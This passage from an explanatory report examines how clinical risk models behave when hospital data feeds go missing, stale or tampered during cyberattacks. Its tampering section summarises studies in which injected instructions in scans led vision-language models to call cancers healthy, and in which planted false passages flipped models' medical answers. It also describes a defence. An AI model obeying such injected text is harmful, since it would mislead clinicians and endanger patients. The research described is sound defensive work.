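Researchers who build a model often use multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different plausible values and averages the results. Mercaldo and Blume (2018) point out in *Missing data and prediction* that doing this properly for a new patient means adding that patient to the original data and running the whole procedure again, which they consider impractical in a clinic. Hospitals therefore tend to use simpler methods.

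The table shows these methods applied to the teaching patient after both blood results are lost. In this example, an assumed 10% of all ward patients have a high lactate and 10% have a high white cell count. Among patients with this heart rate and blood pressure, the assumed rate for each is 50%, with the two results independent of each other.

| Method | What replaces the two blood results | Risk |
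|---|---|---|
| No data lost | The real results, both high | 50% |
| Normal value | Two normal results | 12% |
| Mean imputation | The ward average, 0.1 for each condition | 14% |
| Last value | Yesterday's results, if both were normal | 12% |
| Missingness indicators | Two normal results and a deduction of 0.5 | 8% |
| Separate model for patients without blood tests | Nothing; built on patients whose doctors ordered none | Probably close to 8% |
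| Model-based imputation | An average over the possible results, given heart rate and blood pressure | 29% |
| Vital-signs model built on all patients | Nothing; ignores blood tests even where they exist | 29% |

Mean imputation is still common, though it does little better than assuming normal values, because the average patient on a ward is not very ill. *Predicting venous thromboembolism among hospitalized adults*, a protocol for a model that will predict blood clots in real time, replaces missing measurements with the median. The protocol acknowledges that the gaps will be informative, but notes that multiple imputation would probably need additional models running live.

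Replacing missing values with the population median may be adequate in some settings. Berkelmans, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Population median imputation was noninferior to complex approaches for imputing missing values*, found that the median performed about as well as more elaborate methods in models of cardiovascular risk. But the risk these models predict usually builds up over years, and a missing cholesterol result seldom means that something urgent has gone wrong.

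Carrying forward the last value works well if the patient is stable but badly if the patient is deteriorating, which is when an alert matters most. It may also work less well for groups who are tested less often, because their last known values will tend to be older when a feed fails. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* reports fewer test orders for women, Black patients and publicly insured patients in MIMIC-III, a widely used database of intensive-care records.

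Model-based imputation estimates the missing value from the patient's other data, though no method can recover what the laboratory measured. In the teaching example, it averages four possible risks: 12% if both results are normal, 23% if only the white cell count is high, 31% if only the lactate is high and 50% if both are high. With equal weights, the average is 29%, which is much better than 12% but still just below the alert threshold.

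The spread between those four risks is useful because a clinician who sees "12% to 50%" has a reason to phone the laboratory. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, which describes models for patients hospitalized with COVID-19, proposes reporting such a range along with the average.

Studies of real-time use generally favour this method. *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values improved the application of prediction models* (Nijman, Groenhof and colleagues, 2021) found that it had the lowest error, particularly when several inputs were missing at once, although for some single inputs it was hardly better than using the mean. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* also favours it over using the mean or leaving the input out. That article describes a model for predicting nausea after surgery, whose software calculated the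 risk during the operation, when staff could no longer ask the patient for missing details.

An imputation model needs working inputs, so it is of little use in an outage if the vital signs disappear along with the laboratory results. It can also be wrong for the patients at hand. Nijman, Hoogland and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values in clinical practice*, found that predicted risks matched real outcomes less well when the imputation model came from a different group of patients. An attack that diverts ambulances could cause the same problem by changing which patients a hospital treats.

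Mercaldo and Blume recommend building a separate model, called a pattern submodel, for each pattern of missing data, using only patients with that pattern. They show that this method is at least as accurate as the usual alternatives, whatever the reason data are missing. Their proof and simulations assume that the reason stays the same after the model goes into use. In their real example, which used ten measurements from 9,103 seriously ill patients, all the methods performed about equally well. Pattern submodels performed better only after they altered the data to make one of the gaps strongly informative.

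An outage can also produce a combination of missing inputs that is rare or absent in the original data. With ten inputs, there are 1,024 possible combinations of present and missing values, and only 23 of these combinations occurred among those patients.

The Bordeaux study is weak evidence that pattern submodels outperform multiple imputation. Catoire and colleagues compared them using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. Pattern submodels scored 0.165 and multiple imputation 0.228. But 21.7% of the patients had severe injuries, and predicting a 21.7% risk for every patient would have scored about 0.170. Imputation did worse than that, which suggests a problem with how it worked in this data set. Catoire and colleagues also did not test what happens when the reason data are missing changes.

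The last row of the table is a model that Mercaldo and Blume consider second best. It uses only vital signs and is built on all patients, whether or not they had blood tests. In normal operation, it ignores what a missing blood test can indicate about a patient. During an outage, missing results carry no such information, so this model becomes the right one to use, and a hospital could keep it ready as a fallback.

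Whichever method a hospital chooses, it should test the model and the method together. In *Handling missing predictor values when validating and applying a prediction model*, Hoogland, Barreveld and colleagues recommend treating missing data the same way during validation as in practice. By that logic, if a model will keep running during an outage, the hospital should test it on data with the kind of gaps an outage causes.

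### Do models tolerate missing data?

A recent study seems to show that some models perform almost as well when data are missing. Zhang, Hadfi and Ito (2026), in *Operation-aware Multimodal Clinical Decision Support System for ICU Discharge Risk Assessment*, built models to predict whether patients would return to intensive care within 30 days, using 20,000 stays from MIMIC-III. They then removed up to 30% of the vital-sign channels at random from one model's input, to imitate loose electrodes and bad contacts. Its AUC fell from 0.8258 to 0.8254. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the other inputs provide a safety reserve when monitoring data are lost.

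The study's other results suggest a simpler explanation: the model hardly used the vital signs. A closely related model had an AUC of 0.8251 with vital signs and 0.8227 without them, while vital signs alone gave only 0.6232. If removing all of them lowers the AUC by only 0.0024, removing 30% can't lower it much. Most of the predictive power came from inputs the test left unchanged, such as diagnosis codes and the number of transfers between wards. Hospitals usually finalise diagnosis codes after discharge, so a live model might not have them even when its data feeds are working normally.

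Random dropout also removes much less data than the loss of a feed. The model received eight channels, three of them different measures of blood pressure. If each channel fails independently with a probability of 30%, all three blood pressures will be missing in 2.7% of cases (0.3³) and all eight channels in about one case in 15,000 (0.3⁸). The model therefore nearly always has related measurements to work with, whereas a failed monitoring feed removes all eight channels at once for every patient on it.

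The model may also have been trained on data with gaps. The average body temperature in the data is 69°F, but the median is 95°F, and the average oxygen saturation is 73%, but the median is 95%. Living patients don't have averages like these, so the software probably stored missing vital signs as zeros. The average saturation was 86% among patients who returned to intensive care and 72% among those who did not, so gaps were probably more common in the lower-risk group, possibly because a fifth of the stays were for newborns, who seldom returned. The model may therefore have learned to associate missing vital signs with low risk, which would be wrong in an outage, when high-risk patients' readings go missing too.

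The AUC might not reveal that failure, because it measures only how well a model ranks patients. If a lost feed lowered everyone's log-odds by 2, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same while most of the alerts disappeared. Zhang and colleagues also report a measure that depends on the alert threshold, and it held steady too. But their table lists a slightly different threshold for each level of dropout, so they seem to have retuned it each time, which a hospital could not do in the first hours of an attack.

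The study is reasonable evidence that this model can handle a loose electrode, but it doesn't support the broader claim that combining many kinds of data protects a model from an outage. A more relevant test would remove an important input for every patient at once. *Methods for Handling Missing Variables in Risk Prediction Models* used that design for another purpose, deleting the record of breathlessness for whole groups of patients with chronic lung disease and comparing six ways of handling the missing data. A hospital could run a similar test on its stored data by deleting every laboratory result after a chosen hour, running the model again and counting the alerts that no longer fire.

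## When data are out of date

Missing laboratory results leave gaps that software can count. A feed can also fail while every field stays full, because the last values received remain in place and grow older.

Three times determine how stale a value is. The event time is when someone measured it, which for a blood test means when the nurse drew the blood. The arrival time is when the value reached the model. The decision time is when the model calculates a score or a clinician acts on it. The value's age is the sum of two delays:

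age at decision = (arrival time − event time) + (decision time − arrival time)

The first delay grows when the laboratory falls behind, and the second grows when nothing new arrives. A cyberattack can lengthen both. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* quotes a staff member's post about four-hour delays to results for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, which meant the results were already hours old when they arrived.

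*EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that converts hospital records into a common format and stores the event time and arrival time separately. In a public sample of American records, the arrival time was later than the event time for 71% of timed events. In one case, staff took blood for a thyroid test 40.1 hours after admission, and the result arrived at 48.1 hours. A model making a prediction at hour 44 could not have used the result, and by hour 60 the blood sample would have been almost 20 hours old.

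Ignoring arrival times can make a model look much better than it is. *EHR2Trace* reports an experiment on predicting deaths in which a model built on backdated diagnoses had an AUC of 0.965 when the test data were also backdated. Its AUC was only 0.642 when the test data included only what had arrived by the time of each prediction. A model built on data filtered in the same way had an AUC of 0.829 on the same test data.

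Timestamps in a hospital's database can also be misleading. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) warns that an extracted timestamp may show when someone last modified an item rather than when it was created. A small correction to last week's result could therefore make it look new.

### A maximum age for each input

Potassium levels can become dangerous within hours in a patient with failing kidneys, and blood pressure can collapse in minutes. Each input therefore needs its own maximum age, after which the software treats the value as missing.

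Guidance on how often to measure vital signs is a reasonable starting point for deciding when a reading is too old. The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) gives minimum monitoring frequencies based on NEWS2, a British early warning score that rises as a patient's vital signs become more abnormal. If the latest reading is older than the recommended interval, either nobody has taken a new one or it has not reached the model. The table uses these intervals as age limits for vital signs. Its limit for lactate and potassium is only a suggestion, and each hospital's clinicians should set their own.

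| Input | Proposed maximum age | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Blood group | None | Normally permanent |
| Vital signs, last NEWS2 score 0 | 12 hours | Monitoring at least every 12 hours |
| Vital signs, last score 1–4 | 6 hours | Monitoring at least every 4–6 hours |
| Vital signs, last score 5–6, or 3 for any one sign | 1 hour | Monitoring at least hourly |
| Vital signs, last score 7 or more | A few minutes | Continuous monitoring |
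| Lactate and potassium in an acutely ill patient | A few hours | Clinical judgement |

These limits are less reliable in an outage because the score that sets the limit stops updating too. A patient who last scored 0 could deteriorate for almost 12 hours before the software rejected the old readings. Once staff know when a feed failed, it is safer to stop relying on any vital signs from before that time.

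If there is no guidance for an input, a hospital can estimate how quickly it loses value from its own records. Let ρ be the correlation between a measurement and the same patient's measurement some hours later. It is 1 if patients' values keep their relative positions perfectly and 0 if the old value is useless for predicting the new one. If the average and spread across patients stay constant, the mean squared errors, as multiples of the variance between patients, are:

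- 1 for guessing the average patient's value
- 2(1 − ρ) for carrying the last value forward
- 1 − ρ² for a weighted average of the two, with weight ρ on the old value

The old value is better than the average only while ρ is above 0.5. If ρ has fallen to 0.2, carrying the value forward gives an error of 1.6, which is 60% more than the error from using the average. The weighted average is never worse than either, so in theory software should discount a value gradually as it ages, but a fixed limit is easier to explain and check. Either method could rely on an old value for too long when a patient is deteriorating, because ρ is an average over many patients and most are fairly stable.

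Using old vital signs may do little harm when the gap is short. *Missing data imputation techniques for wireless continuous vital signs monitoring* simulated two-hour gaps in patients' readings and filled them by several methods. Filling the gaps changed the early warning points in 1–2% of simulations for heart rate and temperature, and in up to 8% for oxygen saturation. For several vital signs, drawing a straight line across the gap worked better than carrying the last value forward. But a live model can't draw that line during the gap, because it requires the first reading afterward.

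### How an attack produces stale data

If an interface freezes, the EHR keeps the last values it received, and a model can continue to read them. New results may wait in a buffer, a temporary store for undelivered messages. When the interface restarts, hours of results can arrive within minutes. A model that treats the latest arrival as the latest measurement may then use a lactate result from that morning instead of a newer one that staff typed in by hand. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a safety guide from the US government's health IT office, warns that restarting an interface incorrectly can lose or corrupt data in transit without alerting users. It advises staff to check that the buffers are empty before stopping or restarting a system.

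The same guide recommends keeping a read-only copy of the EHR and updating it at least hourly. The copy is useful to staff who know it is a copy, but it may be an hour behind when the main system fails and about 25 hours behind a day later. A model connected to it would still receive complete, correctly formatted records.

A restored backup can be much older. ONC recommends a complete off-site backup every day. Even if a hospital does this, the backup could lack up to a day of data from before the attack, as well as everything staff have since written on paper. After a long outage like Ascension's, the latest results in the backup could be weeks old.

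Records entered late can also be incomplete or wrong. ASPR TRACIE (2020), a US government information service on health emergencies, published lessons from a cyber incident in Nebraska. When staff caught up on admissions and transfers afterwards, some information was missing and they mixed up some transfers between two sites. They phoned each unit to check which patients were in its beds.

When staff enter readings after downtime, the software needs to record both when each reading was taken and when it was entered. Suppose a nurse writes down a low blood pressure at 14:00 during downtime, and a colleague types it into the EHR at 20:00. If the software records only 20:00, a six-hour-old reading looks new. If it records only 14:00, the patient's history is correct, but anyone who later investigates the model will think the model received the reading six hours earlier than it did.

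### Why carrying the last value forward hides the fault

A frozen feed repeats the last value it delivered, and software that carries values forward does the same by design. A clinician can't tell a current reading from an old one unless the screen shows when each value was measured.

Standard accuracy measures may not expose the problem either. In *When Copying Is Hard to Beat*, Fracarolli and Riezler (2026) tried to predict doctors' daily assessments of patients in a surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim, Germany. The assessments covered 45 items, such as sites of infection and failing organs. Copying the previous day's answers matched 96.19% of the 281,952 answers in the test data but missed all 10,754 that had changed.

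A model that tries to predict changes can easily score worse than copying:

accuracy − accuracy of copying = rA − (1 − r)F

Here r is the share of answers that changed, A is the share of those that the model predicted correctly, and F is the share of unchanged answers for which it wrongly predicted a change. One neural network predicted 20.74% of the changed answers correctly, but wrongly altered 3.73% of the stable ones:

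0.0381 × 0.2074 − 0.9619 × 0.0373 = 0.008 − 0.036 = −0.028

It was therefore 2.8 percentage points less accurate than a method that never predicts a change. A hospital that judged a feed by overall accuracy could conclude that day-old data were nearly perfect.

These assessments probably look more stable than most hospital data. The form displays the previous day's answers, so doctors may sometimes leave them unchanged out of habit. Software also filled in 68.5% of the scored answers from replies to broader questions. Excluding those answers, the share that changed rises from 3.81% to 5.96%. A changed answer doesn't necessarily mean the patient got worse, so the study can't show how many worsening patients a system would miss by copying the previous day's answers.

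The teaching model shows what this can mean for one patient. All four of the patient's measurements are now abnormal, so the correct risk is 50%. The blood results are up to date, but the heart rate and blood pressure froze yesterday, when both were normal. The sum becomes

−4 + 0 + 0 + 1.2 + 0.8 = −2

The model estimates a 12% risk, and no alert fires. It gave the same score when both blood results were missing and the software substituted normal values, but those two gaps could be detected. Here, all four fields contain real measurements from the right patient, so a missingness indicator would flag nothing and any fallback designed for missing data would not activate.

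If the software accepted only vital signs up to six hours old, it would reject yesterday's and could use those fallbacks. If half of patients with these blood results have a fast heart rate and half have low blood pressure, independently of each other, model-based imputation again gives an average risk of 29%. A clinician who sees "vital signs out of date, risk 12% to 50%" can remeasure them at the bedside.

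### Infrastructure shift in the Michigan infection model

The study by Ötles and colleagues is the most direct measurement in this area, because it compares live data with a later, more complete version of the same records. Their model made daily predictions of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that patients often catch in hospital, but clinical staff never saw the scores. Data usually took between a day and a week to reach the research database they had used to build the model. For live use, they created a faster pipeline, in which data on drugs, vital signs and locations arrived with a delay of less than eight hours. The delay allowed for nurses who complete their charting at the end of a shift.

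Infrastructure shift accounted for the whole of the small, non-significant fall in AUC. The Brier scores show the reverse pattern.

| Data | Hospital stays | AUC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research data, 2019–20 | 25,341 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| Research data, 2020–21 | 26,864 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| Live data, 2020–21 | 26,864 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

Ötles and colleagues use the Brier score to assess calibration, or how well predicted risks match the actual frequency of infection. The score worsened by 0.023 between the two years of research data and by only another 0.003 on live data. They note that calibration is sensitive to changes over time, and the COVID-19 pandemic had changed both the patients and the wards.

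The Brier scores are hard to apply to other models, though. Only 0.7% of the patients developed the infection, so a model that predicted a 0.7% risk for everyone would have had a Brier score of about 0.007. The model ranked patients fairly well, but its risk scores were far too high to read as probabilities.

Seventy-seven percent of the model's inputs differed between the live and research data on at least one patient-day. To find which inputs were responsible for the difference in performance, the researchers used data from the first half of the study and replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the research version. Replacing the record of drugs from earlier hospital stays raised the AUC from 0.769 to 0.787, the largest improvement. Replacing the current vital signs lowered it by 0.003. For this model, an incomplete drug history seems to have mattered more than late vital signs,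 although a sepsis model might well show the opposite.

Some inputs changed after they arrived. The flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result, and doctors often cancelled or altered drug orders. The team therefore replaced drug orders with records of the drugs nurses had given. These records arrive later but change less, so the freshest data are not always the best choice.

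The fault that left the model without scores on ten days also delayed some data between mid-December and February. Most stays with extreme differences between live and research scores included many of the days without live scores, usually more than seven. Stale data may have badly distorted the live scores, but the missing scores could also explain the differences. The comparison used each patient's highest score, so some patients' highest live score may be too low because they had no live score on their worst day.

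### Is an old value better than none?

Developers often carry values forward because an old value seems better than nothing. That argument depends on five premises:

1. **The value was correct when someone measured it.** This is usually true when a feed freezes. It is less certain after an attack in which intruders could have changed records or staff may have filed results under the wrong patient.

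2. **The value has changed little since then.** *Validation of a machine learning algorithm for early severe sepsis prediction* defends the method on the grounds that each vital sign depends strongly on earlier readings. This is reasonable for a gap of an hour or two, but not for several days.

3. **A long gap suggests that the patient is stable.** *Predicting High Flow Nasal Cannula Failure in an Intensive Care Unit* carries measurements forward until the next one arrives, because staff usually measure unstable patients more often. In an outage, the length of the gap depends on when the link failed, so it no longer suggests anything about the patient.

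4. **There is no better alternative.** If a patient's last lactate was 4, carrying it forward is safer than substituting a healthy value of 0.7. But staff can often phone the laboratory for the new result, and they can repeat a blood pressure in a minute or two.

5. **The person reading the score knows that the value is old.** This is false if the screen shows only the time of the calculation.

The argument holds for facts that rarely change, such as blood groups and long-term diagnoses, and for brief interruptions in most other inputs. Old results are also useful as a baseline. Yesterday's creatinine level, a measure of kidney function, helps a doctor judge whether today's has risen suddenly, provided the software does not present the old result as today's.

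Most of the premises fail for vital signs and lactate in a long outage, so the software should treat the expired values as missing and display them separately, with the time of measurement. An old abnormal result is still a good reason to check on the patient, but clinicians should not skip a check because an old result was normal.

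## When data have been tampered with

A stale lactate result was correct once, but a tampered one may never have been true of the patient. *Patient informed consent, ethical and legal considerations* lists the three usual pillars of information security as confidentiality, integrity and availability. Stale data are a problem of availability, which means that authorised users can get the data when they need them, while tampering damages integrity, which means that the data are still what someone recorded. After an intruder has altered the data, a feed can still be fully available, with every field filled and up to date.

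### Documented cases

Ransomware groups mainly encrypt and steal data. HAP's *What Drives Health Care Data Breaches?* (2026), which quotes Verizon's annual report on breaches, describes outside attackers as financially motivated. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* describes a shift from stealing data to denying care, whereas HFMA, an American association for healthcare finance, reports a rise in attacks that only steal data. Neither trend involves altering records.

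A criminal would earn nothing by secretly changing a lactate result, because a hospital pays only to end a harm it knows about. They could still profit by claiming to have changed some results, even if the claim were false.

No published report appears to confirm that a ransomware group has altered laboratory results or vital signs. Vumetric's *Ransomware Attacks* (2019) reports that a podiatry practice in California said patient files were possibly "altered" or "corrupted" after an attack. Faulty encryption can also corrupt files, so this is weak evidence of deliberate tampering.

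In a confirmed case of tampering with no reported ransomware, an intruder changed records on 22 February 2026 in MediMap, a New Zealand platform that care homes and hospices use to prescribe and give medicines. The altered fields included names, dates of birth, prescribers, allergies and whether a patient had died, according to RNZ's *MediMap urgently seeks court injunction to protect stolen data after cyber hack*. MediMap said there was no evidence of changes to the medication charts themselves.

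Cyber Daily's *Are we Charlie Kirk?* (2026) reported that an intruder had altered the records of 20 of the 60 residents at one care home. A nurse noticed because residents kept disappearing from the screen shortly before their evening medicines were due. When she searched for one of them by identity number, the record listed the resident as dead. Someone claiming to be the hacker later said the motive was neither political nor financial.

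Staff could easily spot these changes, which listed residents as dead, because they could see that the residents were alive. A deleted allergy is much harder to notice. Even an obvious change could affect clinical AI, because a model that takes its patient list from the record might stop scoring a living patient who is listed as dead.

The lack of confirmed cases involving laboratory results is only mildly reassuring. A careful alteration may go unnoticed, and a noticed discrepancy can be hard to explain. In *Cybersecurity problems in a typical hospital (and probably all of them)*, Thimbleby (2017) describes being an expert witness in a criminal case over patient data that nurses had allegedly fabricated. The case collapsed because the prosecution had relied on flawed data and flawed IT. A mismatch between two records is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove tampering.

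### What researchers have shown

UC San Diego's *How unsecured, obsolete medical record systems and medical devices put patient lives* (2018) describes how researchers altered laboratory results on their way to the patient record. On a test network of laboratory devices and servers, they made normal blood results look like diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. A doctor who believed these results would give insulin, which could put a healthy patient in a coma. The researchers could do this because the HL7 messages were unencrypted and the network did not check who had sent them. The demonstration is eight years old and did not involve a real hospital, so it can't show how many hospitals are exposed today.

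Prediction models are also vulnerable to subtle changes. Liu and Yao (2024) found in *SurvAttack* that making clinically plausible edits to health records worsened survival models' predictions.

In *IoMT-SecAlarmBench*, Ugwuabonyi and Perkins (2026) studied false monitor readings. They inserted short false segments into heart rhythm and pulse recordings from 627 intensive-care records. Because they kept the originals, they could check whether each alarm would have sounded without the attack.

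In a further test, six general-purpose programs for detecting unusual signals, set to flag about 10% of normal segments by mistake, caught 89–98% of sustained attacks that pushed a signal outside its plausible range. But when the false data came from an earlier recording and the two signals still matched each other, the programs' AUC was about 0.5, no better than guessing.

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins also tested a simple alarm that sounds only if both signals agree, a common way to reduce false alarms. Among records with a real emergency, replaying old pulse data silenced 38% of the heart-rate alarms, even though the heart-rhythm signal was untouched. Replaying both signals silenced 48%. The agreement rule therefore lets an attacker silence the alarm by falsifying a single signal. A safer design might alert staff when the signals disagree. The alarm was a research version, so commercial monitors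 may behave differently.

An attacker may be able to make a model miss a cancer without altering the anatomy shown in a scan. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested four AI models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. Some of the images, or the text or images sent with them, contained an instruction to describe the organ as healthy. With these instructions, the share of cancers missed rose from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and newer ones may resist such instructions better. The study did not test scans with a tumour added or removed.

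This kind of attack is called prompt injection, which *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines as input that a model interprets as instructions instead of data. It is a particular problem for language-model assistants that read patient records. *Why Trust Your Agent? (2026)* points out that data and instructions reach the model in the same prompt, so ordinary data tampering can be used to control the model.

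False text can mislead a model even when it contains no instructions. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, added misleading passages to 591 medical exam questions, including fake notes that reported a consensus among specialists. One model changed a correct answer to the wrong one that the passage supported in 29% of cases, and another did so in 52%. Having several AI agents discuss each case did not reliably help (the rates were 27% and 61% in one such system), because every agent read the same false passage.

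When Sakib and colleagues asked a misled model to check the passage separately against the patient's findings, it rejected the passage 84–89% of the time. Their defence, based on this result, separates findings, such as test results, from judgements, such as diagnoses, and removes any judgement that the findings don't support. It reduced the attack's success rate to 4–7%, but in a smaller test, an attacker who could see the answers and rewrite the passage still succeeded in 27–35% of cases.

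The defence assumes that the findings are genuine, and Sakib and colleagues note that an altered laboratory value has to be checked at its source. For example, if someone changed a high lactate result to a normal one, the software could delete a doctor's correct note about sepsis because the findings no longer supported it.

### Changing one lactate result

The patient in the teaching model meets all four conditions and has a 50% risk of sepsis. Suppose that an intruder changes only the lactate, from a high value to a normal one. The sum becomes

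−4 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 0 + 0.8 = −1.2

The risk falls to 23%, and no alert fires. The score would be the same if the lactate were missing and replaced by a normal value, but the tampering leaves no gap or old timestamp for the software to detect, and the altered value is normal for a healthy adult.

A stricter check could compare the lactate with the patient's other results and flag a normal value that appears with this heart rate and blood pressure. But it would also flag every patient with those vital signs whose lactate really is normal, which is half of them under the assumptions used earlier.

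Plausibility checks are good at catching accidents, such as a potassium of 45 typed instead of 4.5, because accidents often produce unlikely values. Someone who falsifies a result carefully will choose a likely value. Statistical checks on the whole feed may catch mass alterations, but changing one lactate result barely affects an average. To detect that change, the hospital needs proof of origin, meaning evidence that the value came from the right device and that nobody has changed it since.

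### Proof of origin

A digital signature can provide this proof automatically:

1. The analyser or laboratory system calculates a short code, called a hash, from the whole message, including the result, unit, patient number and time.
2. It uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature, and sends the signature with the message.
3. The receiving system calculates the hash again and checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone has changed the lactate on the way, the check fails.

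A signature proves only that the message has not changed since a system with the key signed it. If intruders alter the result before then, the system will sign the false value. Intruders with administrator rights, like those in the Irish attack, may also be able to steal the key or use it to sign their own messages. Keeping the key in separate hardware makes it harder to steal, but intruders who control the laboratory system could still send false results to that hardware for signing.

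Yesterday's signed lactate result still has a valid signature if it is resent today, so the receiving system has to check the time and reject repeats. Numbering the messages helps the system detect repeats and also shows whether any are missing. An interface that converts units or reformats a message will break the signature. The interface can sign the new version, but then the hospital has to trust the interface as well.

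Staff can also compare the record with the results stored on the analyser itself. This catches changes made later, in the laboratory system, the interface or the EHR, even if intruders have stolen the signing keys. Staff should read the stored result from the analyser's own screen or a direct printout, since a copy sent over the network could be false too. The method fails if intruders have reached the analyser, which they apparently had not in the Irish attack. Comparing results by hand is slow, so staff would have to start with those that affect urgent treatment.

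For older records, an offline backup made before the intrusion can serve the same purpose, because the intruders can't edit it. They can edit old entries in the live database, so a result there is not automatically safe just because it predates the intrusion. In Ireland, the backup would have had to be more than eight weeks old when the encryption began.

Staff can repeat a measurement without relying on keys or stored data. A nurse can take a new blood sample and read the result directly from an analyser, or check blood pressure with a manual cuff. If staff suspect the first analyser, they need to use a different one. The new result describes the patient now, which is usually what matters for treatment, but it can't prove that the earlier one was false. A lactate, for example, may have fallen because the treatment worked. Staff can't remeasure a patient's history, so they have to ask the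 patient, the family or another doctor about allergies.

### Should staff assume that everything is compromised?

AMC PSO, a patient-safety organisation whose expert group came mainly from Boston-area hospitals, advises staff to "initially assume that full compromise of systems has occurred". The reason is that nobody knows at first how far the intruders got, and finding out can take weeks. AMC PSO also warns that clinicians may try to use systems before anyone has approved them, which adds to the confusion about which ones are safe. The advice is expert consensus and carries a disclaimer that it is not a standard of care.

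Most of the data may still be good, and discarding good data loses useful information. The table shows the teaching patient's risk under three policies. Model-based imputation replaces any value that the software ignores, with the same assumptions as before.

| Data the software uses | Risk if the lactate is genuine (high) | Risk if someone changed it to normal |
|---|---|---|
| All four values | 50%, alert | 23%, no alert |
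| Everything except lactate | 37%, alert | 37%, alert |
| Vital signs only | 29%, no alert | 29%, no alert |

Ignoring the lactate alone protects this patient from the falsification, but it would raise a false alarm for a similar patient whose lactate really was normal. It also requires the hospital to know which result to distrust, which is unlikely in the first hours of an attack. Ignoring both blood results loses the alert even if nobody has tampered with anything.

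In the MediMap case, the company took the whole platform offline and nurses had to rebuild medication charts on paper, as Kaitiaki's *‘We are scared for our residents and ourselves’* (2026) reported. In RNZ's *Patient data changed as major NZ health app MediMap hacked* (2026), a worker at one care home said it had to double the number of registered nurses on each shift just to give medicines, and that residents were at high risk of getting them late. Yet the intruder had apparently left the medication charts alone, unlike other parts of the record.

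That doesn't make the shutdown a mistake, because nobody could have known this on the first day. McBeth (2026) reported in *MediMap begins phased restoration after security incident* that restoration began eight days after the breach, once MediMap had completed a forensic review. Care homes with unaltered records came back first, and staff had to confirm the details flagged by the investigation before using the platform again. This is a reasonable compromise between trusting all the data and discarding them.

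The assume-compromise rule suits a prediction model better than it suits a clinician. A model can't examine the patient or phone the laboratory, so it should not treat a feed as reliable until staff have verified the source. Clinicians can use doubtful data as a lead. If the record lists a penicillin allergy, they can usually choose another drug while they check, but if it lists no allergies, they should ask before giving penicillin. Staff should repeat a doubtful laboratory test, as they would an old one, before giving a treatment that would be dangerous if the result were false, such as insulin or potassium.

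## Detecting a failing feed

Most feed failures are crude, and simple checks can catch many of them within minutes. Software may be unable to detect subtler tampering, such as an intruder carefully changing one lactate result. The table lists eight checks, roughly in order of the effort they require.

| Check | Missing data | Stale data | Tampered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection signals | Only if a broken link is the cause | Only if a broken link is the cause | No |
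| Message counts | Yes, for large losses | Only if new messages stop | Only mass deletions or additions |
| Age of the newest value | Yes | Yes, if the measurement times are right | No |
| Format and units | Only if a changed code or field is the cause | No | Only careless changes |
| Agreement between sources | Yes | Yes | Yes, if one source is untouched |
| Tests of the input distribution | Large losses | Rarely | Only mass changes |
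| Estimates of performance without outcomes | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Incident flag set by staff | Yes, once staff know | Yes, once staff know | Yes, even on suspicion |

### Connections and message counts

The simplest check is whether two systems are still connected. A system that receives an HL7 message normally returns an acknowledgement, so the sender can raise an alarm if acknowledgements stop. A system can also send a heartbeat, a small message it repeats at fixed intervals even when it has no results to deliver. Both signals test only the link. If the laboratory's database freezes while its interface keeps working, the heartbeat continues but no results arrive.

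Counting the results themselves can catch that fault, but some silences are normal. If results arrive independently of one another and at a steady average rate, the number that arrive in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of receiving none is then

P(no results) = e^(−λt)

where λ is the usual number per hour and t is the length of the period in hours. For a ward that normally receives 12 results an hour, an empty hour has a probability of about 0.000006, so a fault is a much better explanation than chance. At night, with 3 results an hour, the probability is 5%. Two empty hours in a row have a probability of 0.25%.

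Rearranging the formula gives the wait needed for a chosen false-alarm probability α:

t = ln(1/α) / λ

If α is 0.1%, the software has to wait 35 minutes in the daytime and 2.3 hours at night. A shorter wait means more false alarms. Suppose a hospital has 20 such wards and eight quiet hours a night. If the software raised an alarm after every empty hour, there would be about eight false alarms a night (20 × 8 × 5%). Checking two-hour blocks instead would reduce that to about one every five nights, but the software would take twice as long to notice a real failure.

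Counting results across all the wards helps detect a fault that affects all of them. At night the wards receive 60 results an hour between them, so the chance of a working feed going ten minutes without any is only 0.00005.

The Poisson assumption often understates the chance of an hour with no results, because one blood sample can produce several results at once. If the 12 results an hour in the daytime come from an average of three samples with four results each, the chance of an empty hour is 5%, not 0.0006%. Counting samples is therefore safer than counting results. The normal rate also varies with ward rounds and weekends, so the hospital should calculate it from its own records for each hour of the week.

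The failure of one analyser is harder to detect than the loss of the whole laboratory. If an analyser produces a quarter of the ward's results, its failure lowers the average from 12 an hour to 9. Nine or fewer results arrive in 24% of normal hours, so a single low count is almost useless as a warning. After T hours the expected shortfall is 3T and the standard deviation of the normal count is √(12T), so the shortfall takes 12 hours to reach three standard deviations. If the software counts that analyser's results separately, the expected rate is 3 an hour and two hours without a result are already suspicious, but each extra counter adds false alarms.

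A hospital can detect a failing feed even during quiet hours by sending an artificial result for a fictitious patient every five minutes. If the model's input program misses three in a row, something is wrong. This tests only the route after the artificial result enters, so it would not reveal a broken analyser.

### Age, format and agreement between sources

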